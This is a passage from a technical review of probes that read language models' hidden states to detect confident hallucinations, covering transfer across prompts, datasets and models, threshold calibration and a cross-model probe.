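If blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2, and one other city has all the remaining probability both before and after, JS is 0.19. If the probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, JS is 0.005. The researchers called an error "associated" if its JS was higher than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For Llama, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not.

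They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from right answers. The table shows Llama's AUROCs.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

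Mistral's results were similar. The best probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

The second column supports this. Popularity alone, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, scored 0.87, so most of the probes' success on unassociated errors could come from detecting obscure people. For the least popular people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors.

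The first column is less clear. Popularity and token probability were useless for detecting associated errors, so this is close to a test in which correct and incorrect answers are matched for certainty and rarity. The best probe still got 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so it was detecting something else. That might be a weak sign of error, or it might be the type of question, if the model makes more associated errors about, say, dates of birth than about spouses. Testing the probe on one type of question at a time would separate these explanations.

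Some of the overlap with right answers also comes from selection. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the person's name more than the average right answer does, so the method picks out errors that resemble recall. But the same similarity appears in measurements that weren't used for the selection, including the size of the hidden states at the person's name.

The last-token probe may also have been weaker because it used only the last layer. Cho and colleagues found that, for models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network.

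Even so, these results suggest that Tan's probes, which scored 0.75 to 0.86, may have done better than 0.69 partly because the self-consistent errors included unfamiliar subjects. The models, questions and layers also differ, so the size of this effect is unknown. Adding a popularity baseline to Tan's experiment would give a first estimate.

### Right answers the model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, provide evidence on the other side. They asked whether a model's hidden states can identify a right answer that the model itself doesn't give. For each question they define knowledge as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right one scores higher:

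K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

The score can come from token probabilities, P(True) or a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average K than any score based on the model's outputs.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. These are its scores for the six candidates:

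| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Token probability ranks three of them correctly, so K is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so K is 1.

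The full experiment used about 1,700 questions and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe had the highest K for every model and type of question. Its relative gain in K over the best output-based score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9%, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Difficulty, topic and rarity can't explain this, since the probe compares answers to the same question. Token probability can't explain it either, because it was extremely low for the right answers.

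However, the added answers came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model, so they could differ in style. A good control would be to add answers that are right for *other* questions, such as the manufacturer of a different vehicle. If the probe ranked those highly too, it would be responding to something other than the truth.

Ranking answers is also easier than detecting an error, because a hallucination detector usually has to judge one answer without seeing the alternatives. In the Volvo example, the probe's scores estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject both right answers along with "BMW". A user who saw only "Volvo" with a score of 0.08 would have no reason to trust the answer.

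The practical gain was small as well. Choosing the sample the probe rated best among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the right answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%.

### Which high-certainty errors does each argument cover?

The two arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different errors.

| High-certainty error | Does the model hold the right answer? | Argument that applies |
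|---|---|---|
| CM error | Yes, another prompt brings it out | Hidden knowledge, and perhaps shared recall |
| Right answer stored but never produced | Yes | Hidden knowledge |
| False belief repeated under every prompt | Probably not | Shared recall |
| Same wrong guess every time about an unfamiliar subject | No | Neither, but a probe may detect the unfamiliarity |

If a probe can detect traces of the right answer, CM errors seem the most promising for it, and the ordinary probe's good results in *HACK* fit this. A false belief offers much less to detect. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may recall "Sydney" the same way it recalls "Paris" for France.

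Selecting for certainty probably makes shared recall more important. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors in Cheang's data, but the model's certainty was about as high for them as for its right answers. If half of them passed a certainty threshold and only 5% of the unassociated errors did, about two-thirds of the high-certainty errors would be associated.

The "perhaps" in the first row marks the main open question. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace could still have the information that he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could give the right answer under another prompt, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't separate certain errors from uncertain ones. Running Simhi's knowledge test on Cheang's associated errors would separate those where the model has the relevant knowledge from those where it doesn't. If a probe detects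 traces of the right answer, it should do clearly better than 0.69 on the first group and worse on the second.

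## Does a probe carry over to other prompts, datasets and tasks?

In everyday use, a detector has to handle questions that differ from its training examples. A user might word the request differently, ask about another subject or want a long answer instead of a few words. The tests in this section keep the language model the same and change what it is asked.

### Other prompts

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate errors on known questions from right answers under one of four kinds of prompt (realistic, truthful, persona and Alice–Bob), then tested them under the other three. The probes were linear support vector machines, which compute the same kind of weighted sum as logistic regression but choose the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. They read layer 15 at the last token of the answer. The researchers used up to 1,000 examples per class, with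 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, probes tested on a kind of prompt they had not seen in training did less than 5% worse than probes trained on that kind. Results were similar for Mistral and Gemma, and on Natural Questions. This makes it less likely that the probes only recognise the text of the inducing prompt, a rival explanation from the previous section, since such probes should fail when the text changes.

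However, the test covers all errors on known questions, not CM errors alone. Suppose half the answers in the test set are wrong and a fifth of those errors are CM, so that CM errors make up a tenth of the set. If the probe's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on CM errors and stayed the same on everything else, its overall accuracy would fall by only 3 points.

The questions also come from the same dataset, and some may appear in both training and testing. The errors under any two kinds of prompt had a Jaccard similarity of 0.29 to 0.47, so for sets of equal size, 45% to 64% of the errors under one prompt also occur under the other. If the researchers split each set separately, roughly 31% to 45% of the test errors would involve questions the probe had already seen as errors in training. They don't describe preventing this. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of prompt has no such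 advantage, so the overlap could hide part of the drop in performance on a different kind of prompt. Using each question only for training or only for testing, across all prompts, would remove the problem.

### From science questions to trivia

Tan and colleagues provide the clearest test of specialised probes on a new dataset. They trained probes on self-consistent errors from SciQ and tested them on self-consistent errors from TriviaQA, and vice versa. They did the same for inconsistent errors.

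In the table, "loss" is the AUROC of a probe trained on the test dataset minus that of a probe trained on the other dataset. A negative loss means the probe trained on the other dataset did better.

| Model and test dataset | Self-consistent: AUROC after transfer | Loss | Inconsistent: AUROC after transfer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.73 | 0.063 | 0.91 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.053 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
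| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.75 | 0.076 | 0.86 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.089 | 0.89 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.90 | −0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.064 | 0.92 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.78 | −0.004 | 0.86 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.124 | 0.86 | 0.049 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.059 | 0.89 | 0.023 |

Self-consistent errors had the larger loss in seven of the eight rows. If both kinds of error transferred equally well and the rows were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. The rows aren't fully independent, because each model appears twice. The odd result for Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ also lowers the average loss for inconsistent errors. Without that row, the average loss is 0.066 for self-consistent errors and 0.033 for inconsistent ones.

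Part of the difference comes from the AUROC scale, which leaves less room for change near 1, but the drop is still larger for self-consistent errors when measured in standard deviations. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the average gap between right and wrong answers shrinks by about 23% for self-consistent errors (from 1.23 to 0.95 standard deviations) and by about 10% for inconsistent ones (from 1.89 to 1.71).

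This is expected if uncertainty looks much the same in both datasets, because a probe for inconsistent errors can then keep using signs of uncertainty when the subject changes. A probe for self-consistent errors has to rely on something else, which seems to depend more on the questions.

On self-consistent errors, probes transferred better from TriviaQA to SciQ than in the other direction. Probes trained on TriviaQA lost an average of 0.035 on SciQ, while probes trained on SciQ lost 0.082 on TriviaQA. This may be because TriviaQA covers many more subjects than SciQ, which is a set of science exam questions.

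The transferred probes were not trained on the test dataset, so comparing them with methods that need no training is fairer. They still beat the best of those methods on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight rows, by 0.03 to 0.19. The exception was Mistral on TriviaQA, where the probe scored 0.69 and P(True) 0.75. So the probes find something that carries over between datasets. But in the bell-curve model, a user willing to withhold 5% of right answers would catch about a quarter of self-consistent errors with a transferred probe, compared with a third for one trained on the test dataset.

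### Why might a new subject be harder than a new prompt?

Suppose right answers have an average hidden state of (0, 0), wrong answers have an average of (2, 2), and the probe's weights are (1, 1). The average scores are then 0 and 4. If a new prompt adds (0.5, −0.3) to every hidden state, every score rises by 0.2 and the ranking stays the same. Now suppose wrong answers in another subject have an average of (2, −2). This is as far from the right answers as (2, 2) is, but the probe gives both groups an average score of 0.

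Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found signs of the second situation. They trained ordinary correctness probes on seven datasets, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for facts. They transferred poorly to and from the datasets of biology questions and mathematics problems. In a plot of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, the points grouped mainly by task and secondarily by whether the answer was right.

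They also compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for weights at right angles. Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7. More similar probes generally transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

"Orthogonal" overstates this somewhat. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.4 would indicate a lot of shared structure. If the hidden states varied equally in every direction, a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 on its own task would get these scores on a task with a different ideal direction:

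| Cosine similarity | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show that a probe can lose much of its accuracy on a new task and still do clearly better than chance.

In a single informal result posted on a forum, an independent researcher reported that two truth directions in Llama 3.1 8B, one from ordinary factual questions and the other from TruthfulQA, were almost unrelated (cosine similarity −0.12). TruthfulQA rewards a model for rejecting popular misconceptions, which may be a different task from recalling a fact. If the result holds up, the good scores of ordinary probes on TruthfulQA would be weaker evidence that they detect confident errors in general.

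Moving from SciQ to TriviaQA is a fairly small change, since both ask for short factual answers. Tan's average loss of 0.059 may therefore underestimate the loss on mathematics problems or specialist medical questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) studied a related kind of detector, which uses the activity of selected neurons instead of the whole hidden state. In tests on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the detector's average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area but only 0.563 across six areas.

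### Does more varied training help?

When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their datasets, covering several subjects, performance still dropped substantially on the seventh. A more complex classifier, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) is more optimistic about transfer. It argues that a model has some truth directions that apply to many subjects and others that apply to only one, and that training on several subjects together can find the general ones even when probes trained on a single subject don't transfer. It also cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results. Six datasets may therefore be too few to train a probe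 that transfers.

These studies concern truth or correctness in general. Collecting 40 datasets of high-certainty errors would be much harder because such errors are rare. An easier first experiment would be to train a probe on Tan's self-consistent errors from both SciQ and TriviaQA and test it on a third dataset.

### Confident errors about company finances

*Confidently Wrong* (2026; a different paper from *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*) tested a linear probe on financial questions where the model gave the same answer in eight further samples. The probe had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77 on these answers, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single score based on the model's output. The probe's advantage was largest when the model had read the right numbers but applied the wrong operation, such as adding instead of subtracting, and when it got the sign of the answer wrong.

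This advantage didn't hold for transfer between FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of questions about financial reports. Transfer in either direction reduced the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. The loss is at least as large as Tan's average, so a shared subject evidently isn't enough for a probe to transfer well. The type of calculation and the layout of the data may matter as well.

One possible reason is that much of what the probe detected may have been the difficulty of the question, and the features that make a question difficult can vary between datasets. A probe that read the hidden state before the model began its answer recovered most of the advantage, and using the answer added at most 0.04. However, this result comes from testing a probe on confident answers rather than training it on confident errors, so it doesn't show whether such training would have transferred better.

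### Long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to score every token, because a long answer can mix true and false claims. The probes were trained to detect invented or incorrect entities, such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the entities using web search, and a human who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. An entity's score was the highest score of any of its tokens.

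For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on long answers carried over fairly well to TriviaQA, scoring less than 0.05 below probes trained on TriviaQA itself. Probes trained on short answers carried over less well to long answers. They stayed about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, however many short examples the researchers added. This matters for specialised probes because both Simhi's and Tan's groups train only on short answers.

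Obeso and colleagues also trained probes on a mixture of long and short answers and tested them on two datasets they had left out of training, HealthBench (medical conversations) and MATH (competition mathematics). The table compares the linear probe's AUROC with that of the best of three uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: uncertainty | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.3-70B: uncertainty | Llama-3.3-70B: probe |
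|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| HealthBench (left out) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| MATH (left out) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact. The training prompts covered many fields, including biology and law, so HealthBench may have differed from them mainly in the style of its questions.

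The MATH result is more surprising, since the probes were trained on entities and most mathematical mistakes don't involve any. But the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, which could give longer solutions higher scores. If each token independently has a 1% chance of a misleadingly high score, a 100-token solution has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 200-token solution has an 87% chance. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions and to produce more mistakes, so a detector based on length alone would be a useful control.

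These probes were trained on errors of every kind. Obeso and colleagues didn't separate confident errors from uncertain ones, so we can't tell from the results how well the probes detect a false name that the model would repeat in every sample.

### Reasoning, retrieved documents and other languages

No published study appears to have tested a specialised probe on reasoning traces, retrieved documents or a second language. The available studies use ordinary detectors, and their results vary.

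*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested correctness probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The probes transferred well between MATH and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but unreliably from logic puzzles to mathematics. This resembles Azizian's data, where probes transferred more easily between similar tasks.

In systems that answer from retrieved documents, a hallucination usually means a claim that the documents don't support, even if it is true. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors performed much worse when moved between tasks in RAGTruth, a collection of such answers, or from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD to RAGTruth. No method transferred consistently, and elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over simple linear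 probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better results, with scores of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another dataset, HaluEval. But those probes read the hidden states of a separate observer model, so the results don't show whether a probe on the model that wrote the answer would do as well.

*CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models in English and Arabic. Detectors carried over between the languages for some models, including Phi4-mini and Ministral, and those using hidden states transferred better than those using the other features tested. Transfer was hardest when both the language and the subject changed. A model might repeat a false answer every time in English but be less certain or answer correctly in Arabic, so a training set of high-certainty errors would need new certainty labels in each language.

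Probes can also transfer well from one dataset to another but poorly in the reverse direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and got an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.587 on MNLI. These probes predicted whether the model would judge its own answer to be right, not whether the answer was actually right.

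### A good ranking can come with a bad threshold

AUROC doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so it can overstate how well a probe transfers. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve, and every score rises by one standard deviation on a new dataset. A threshold that used to withhold 5% of right answers would then withhold 26%. *Grounding Probes* found that its default threshold became less suitable after transfer, despite the good results on HaluEval.

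Azizian and colleagues trained ordinary probes on six tasks and aimed to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. They used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold for accepting an answer using labelled examples that the probe hasn't trained on. This method guarantees the limit only if the new questions resemble those examples. They also tried a multi-task version that accounts for how much the tasks differ.

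| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The default threshold was unreliable. In a fifth of the runs, the probe accepted about 69% or more of the wrong answers. The version for several tasks limited this rate, but only by rejecting about three-quarters of the right answers.

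A user could set a better threshold with labelled answers from the new dataset. If the user sets it on 200 right answers and aims to withhold 5% of right answers, the true rate would typically be between about 3.5% and 6.5%. Labelling these answers takes far less work than building a new set of high-certainty errors, but changing the threshold can't improve how the probe ranks answers.

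## Can a probe, or its training data, be moved to another model?

A probe takes one particular model's hidden states as its input, so a developer who switches to a new model needs a new probe. Building one from scratch means collecting and labelling a new set of errors. The developer could try to reuse three things instead:

| What to reuse | What it would save | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The list of questions that cause errors | Searching thousands of questions for errors | Models mostly get different questions wrong |
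| The labelled answers | Generating and grading answers | The new model may not be certain of the same answers |
| The probe's weights | Almost everything except a final check | The two models' hidden states have different axes |

### Do two models get the same questions wrong?

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Few of Qwen's questions would therefore belong in the training set for a Llama probe.

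This comparison covers only one pair of models, which differ in size as well as family. The larger model presumably makes fewer errors overall, so two models of similar size might have more in common.

Random variation in the labels also limits the overlap. In the earlier example, the self-consistent set contains 86 errors that the model gives with probability 0.99 per draw and 21 that it gives with probability 0.90. If researchers drew 15 new samples from the same model, only about 73% of these errors would appear in all 15, so 73% is a fairer maximum for the overlap than 100%.

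In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B made on known questions, and found Jaccard similarities of 0.09 to 0.16 between models. The comparison included errors of any certainty, so it doesn't show how much CM errors overlap.

The meaning of these figures depends on the denominator. Suppose two models can both answer 100 questions, each gets 5 of them wrong under a new prompt, and one question is in both sets of errors:

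| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors as a share of questions that either model gets wrong (the usual Jaccard similarity) | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| Shared errors as a share of all questions both models can answer | 1/100 | 0.01 |
| Questions on which both are right or both are wrong, as a share of all questions | 92/100 | 0.92 |

For pairs of models, *HACK* describes using the second denominator. But the models got only about 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA questions wrong, so that denominator could hardly give a result above 0.07, even if all of one model's errors were shared. The reported figures therefore probably use the usual denominator. According to a footnote, each union contains at least a few hundred examples, which fits the usual denominator better, since any two of the models could both answer about 14,000 of the TriviaQA questions.

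The third measure may explain a conflicting result. The first version of the 2024 paper by Simhi and colleagues reported similarities of 0.8 to 0.95 for nearly the same comparison. Its calculation may have counted questions that both models answered correctly as matches, in which case the high values would mostly reflect how rare errors are.

For sets of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.09 to 0.16 means that 17% to 28% of one model's errors are also errors for the other. This is more than chance would produce, since two models that each got a random 5% of questions wrong would have an expected similarity of about 0.03, or about 0.05 if each got 10% wrong. So some questions tend to cause errors in several models. But changing the model changes the set of errors much more than changing the prompt does, since a single model's errors under two kinds of prompt had a similarity of 0.29 to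 0.47.

The models can answer mostly the same questions, but they get different ones wrong when the prompt changes. The sets of questions they can answer had a similarity of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, which means that two models share roughly 90% and 78% of those questions.

One model's list of errors is still a good place to start looking for a new model's errors. If 0.12 is a typical similarity, about 21% of the listed questions would also cause errors in the new model, compared with about 5% of all known questions on TriviaQA and 10% on Natural Questions. Testing the listed questions first would find errors about four times as fast on TriviaQA and twice as fast on Natural Questions. However, the list would miss about four-fifths of the new model's errors, so the developer would still need to search the rest of the dataset.

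Errors shared by several models also need more checking. If a dataset's reference answer is wrong, the models may all give the right answer and be marked wrong. This is mainly a risk for self-consistent errors. Simhi's method largely avoids it, because the model must first give the dataset's answer six times out of six.

### Can answers from elsewhere train a model's probe?

In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a probe has to be trained on the model's own errors. They trained one probe on a generic dataset and another on a model-specific one, then tested both on the model's answers to questions it could answer.

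| | Generic training set | Model-specific training set |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | The dataset's answers | Right answers the model gave |
| Wrong answers | Plausible false answers that a language model wrote on request | The model's own errors on known questions |
| Prompt | Starts with example questions that have wrong answers | The same |

The researchers used the same models, type of probe and amount of data as in the previous section's test of transfer between prompts, but they tried many layers.

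The generic probe was always worse. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to read off precisely. *HACK* reports the same conclusion in a footnote, without describing the experiment or giving figures. The 2024 paper also cites an earlier study by CH-Wang and colleagues, in which a generic detector did worse on particular datasets than detectors trained on them.

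There are at least three possible reasons for the result, and they have different implications for reusing data.

The first is that the model didn't write the generic answers. A model might give the dataset's right answer a probability of 0.6 and an invented wrong answer 0.01, so a probe can separate them by treating improbable answers as wrong. This is the teacher-forcing problem from earlier. That rule is much less useful on the model's own greedy answers, which tend to be fairly probable whether right or wrong, and it fails completely on high-certainty errors.

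The second is that the generic set mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, while the test contains only known questions. Errors on known questions seem to differ from errors on unknown questions in the hidden states. In a separate experiment, a linear classifier sorted answers into correct answers and these two kinds of error with 60% to 70% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

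The third is simply that the model-specific training set resembled the test set more closely, as both came from the same procedure.

None of these reasons shows that *another model's* real errors would make poor training data. Such errors might be better training examples than invented ones because a language model actually made them. To check this, a researcher could have Llama read Mistral's right and wrong answers, train a probe on Llama's hidden states, and test it on Llama's own errors.

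For a specialised probe, though, reusing another model's answers has a further problem, because the correctness labels carry over but the certainty labels don't. "Sydney" is wrong whichever model gives it, but Mistral might assign it a probability of 0.95 and Llama only 0.10.

The toy probe with one number for uncertainty and one for another sign of error shows how much this could matter. Right answers average (0, 0), uncertain errors (2, 0) and certain errors (0, 1). A probe trained only on certain errors has an AUROC of 0.76 on such errors. Suppose instead that the training errors are another model's certain errors, and that only 10% of them are also certain errors for the new model, close to the overlap Tan and colleagues found. If the other 90% look like uncertain errors in the new model's hidden states, the probe's AUROC on the new model's certain errors falls to 0.52.

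A developer could reduce this problem by keeping only the wrong answers that the new model also gives a high probability. The check takes one pass through the model per answer, which is much less compute than drawing 15 samples. But this filtering might leave only about a tenth of the errors.

A probe also can't learn from generic data which questions will cause errors. Each question comes with both a right and a wrong answer, so the hidden state at the end of the question gets both labels. With the model's own answers, each question has a single label. Simhi and colleagues got promising results from probes trained this way, which could warn of an error before the model answers.

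They also trained the generic probes at the end of the answer and applied them at the end of the question, where the probes did no better than chance. This was a harsh test, because even model-specific probes lost accuracy when moved from one position to the other. The accuracy of the model-specific probes was close to chance on Natural Questions, and on TriviaQA it approached 60% to 70% only for some models and layers.

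### Why can't a developer copy the weights?

The most obvious obstacle to moving a probe is the size of the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B but 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe for Llama therefore has 512 too many weights for Qwen.

Copying a probe to another model usually fails even when the hidden states are the same size, because the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary. Suppose we swap the first two numbers in every hidden state of a model, and also swap the matching weights in every part of the model that reads or writes them. The model's answers stay the same, but a probe trained before the swap now applies its first two weights to the wrong numbers.

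For example, let the probe's weights be (2, 0.5) and the hidden state for some answer be (1, 0.2). The weighted sum is 2.1. After the swap, the hidden state is (0.2, 1) and the sum is 0.9, although the answer is the same. Separately trained models differ in much more complicated ways.

A base model and its instruction-tuned version are a likely exception. The tuned version starts from the base model's weights, so its axes probably stay similar, and a copied probe might still work. *HACK* includes both versions of three models, so its data could provide a first test. But a specialised probe would have few base-model examples to learn from, since Huang and colleagues found far fewer confident errors in base models than in tuned ones.

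### What could a linear map transfer?

If two models represent similar information along different axes, a developer could learn to translate between them. Both models read the same texts, and the developer saves a pair of hidden states for each, h_old and h_new. The next step is to find the matrix M and the constant vector c that minimise

Σ ‖M·h_new + c − h_old‖²

The old probe, with weights w and intercept b, can then score the translated hidden state:

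w·(M·h_new + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is another linear probe, with weights Mᵀw, that works directly on the new model. In the example above, the learned M would swap the two numbers back. The new weights would be (0.5, 2), and the sum for (0.2, 1) would again be 2.1.

Learning M requires no labels, which is its main advantage. A map from Qwen's 3,584 numbers to Llama's 4,096 has about 14.7 million entries, but each of Llama's numbers has its own regression with only 3,584 weights. Without a penalty on large weights, fitting the map takes at least several thousand pairs of hidden states, which a developer can produce from any collection of questions and answers. The models may split words into tokens differently, so it is simplest to pair the hidden states at the end of each answer. The developer also has to choose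 which layers to pair.

With ordinary least squares, training a linear probe on the new model to predict the old probe's weighted sums is simpler than learning the whole map first, and gives exactly the same weights. Both methods therefore fit the new probe to the old probe's outputs, including its mistakes.

A map can also look accurate and still lose the difference between right and wrong answers. If the map reproduces 95% of the variation in the old model's hidden states, and that difference accounts for only 1% of the variation, the difference could be entirely in the missing 5%. This is more likely if the texts used to learn the map contain few wrong answers. A partial loss also makes the probe less accurate. In the bell-curve model, AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.73 if the map adds as much independent noise to the probe's score as there already is among right answers.

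High-certainty errors present a more basic problem. Suppose the old model correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, while the new one gives Sydney with high certainty. When the old model processes "Sydney", its hidden state may indicate an error. But the map's only input is the new model's hidden state, and if that looks the same for "Sydney" as for a correct answer, the translated versions will too. A map can transfer a way of reading hidden states, but not the factual information stored in the old model. Using that information requires running the old model on the answer, as the cross-model probe in the next section does with a second model.

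The new model may also lack the signal that the old probe relies on. On PopQA, Kazei's probes beat text classifiers by a wide margin for Llama 3.2 3B but only narrowly for two Qwen3 models. If Llama's training created most of that signal, a probe mapped to Qwen would have little signal to use.

Neither Simhi's nor Tan's group reports testing a learned map, so their work doesn't show whether one could transfer a probe for high-certainty errors to another model. Tan and colleagues' method uses two models, but they train a separate probe on the second model's hidden states. They have labelled self-consistent errors from four models on the same two datasets, which is most of what a test of a learned map would need.

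The fairest baseline for a transferred probe would be one trained from scratch on a small number of the new model's errors, perhaps 50 or 200, since a developer needs some labelled answers anyway to choose a threshold. The developer might also combine the two approaches by replacing the usual penalty λ‖w‖², which pulls the weights towards zero, with λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ contains the transferred weights. The new probe would then stay close to the old one unless different weights fitted the new model's errors clearly better.

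## Does it help to have a second model read the answer?

If a model firmly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, its hidden states may contain little sign of the mistake, but a second model may have learned the right answer. Tan and colleagues therefore built a cross-model probe, which uses a second model's hidden states along with those of the model that answered.

### How the cross-model probe works

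Call the first model M and the second model V. The method has five steps:

1. M answers the question with greedy decoding.
2. A probe on M's hidden state at the last token of the answer gives a suspicion score, s_M.
3. V processes the question and M's answer in a single pass, without generating any text.
4. A separate probe, trained on V's hidden states, gives a second score, s_V.
5. The final score is (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

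Both probes are trained on the same labels, which record whether *M's* answer was wrong. The labels don't depend on whether V would have made the same mistake.

Suppose M gives "Sydney" in every sample. Its own probe finds little wrong and returns 0.35, but V's probe returns 0.85. With λ = 0.5, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.60. The table adds three more invented answers:

| Answer | s_M | s_V | Combined, λ = 0.5 |
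|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" (wrong) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Another wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Right answer A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Right answer B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each probe alone correctly ranks three of the four pairs of wrong and right answers, so its AUROC is 0.75. The combined score ranks all four correctly because the two probes miss different errors.

Tan and colleagues chose λ by trying 21 values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one with the best validation result. The chosen value only roughly indicates how much each model contributes. For example, if one probe's scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 while the other's range from 0 to 1, the second will dominate even at λ = 0.5.

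### How much did the second model add?

The second model was Llama-3.1-70B for Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-14B for the three other models. The table shows the combined AUROC on self-consistent errors and the gain over M's own probe, first for probes trained on the test dataset and then for probes trained on the other dataset.

| Model and test dataset | Same dataset: AUROC | Gain | Other dataset: AUROC | Gain |
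|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.87 | 0.074 | 0.83 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.80 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.84 | 0.015 | 0.82 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.046 | 0.87 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.81 | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.050 |
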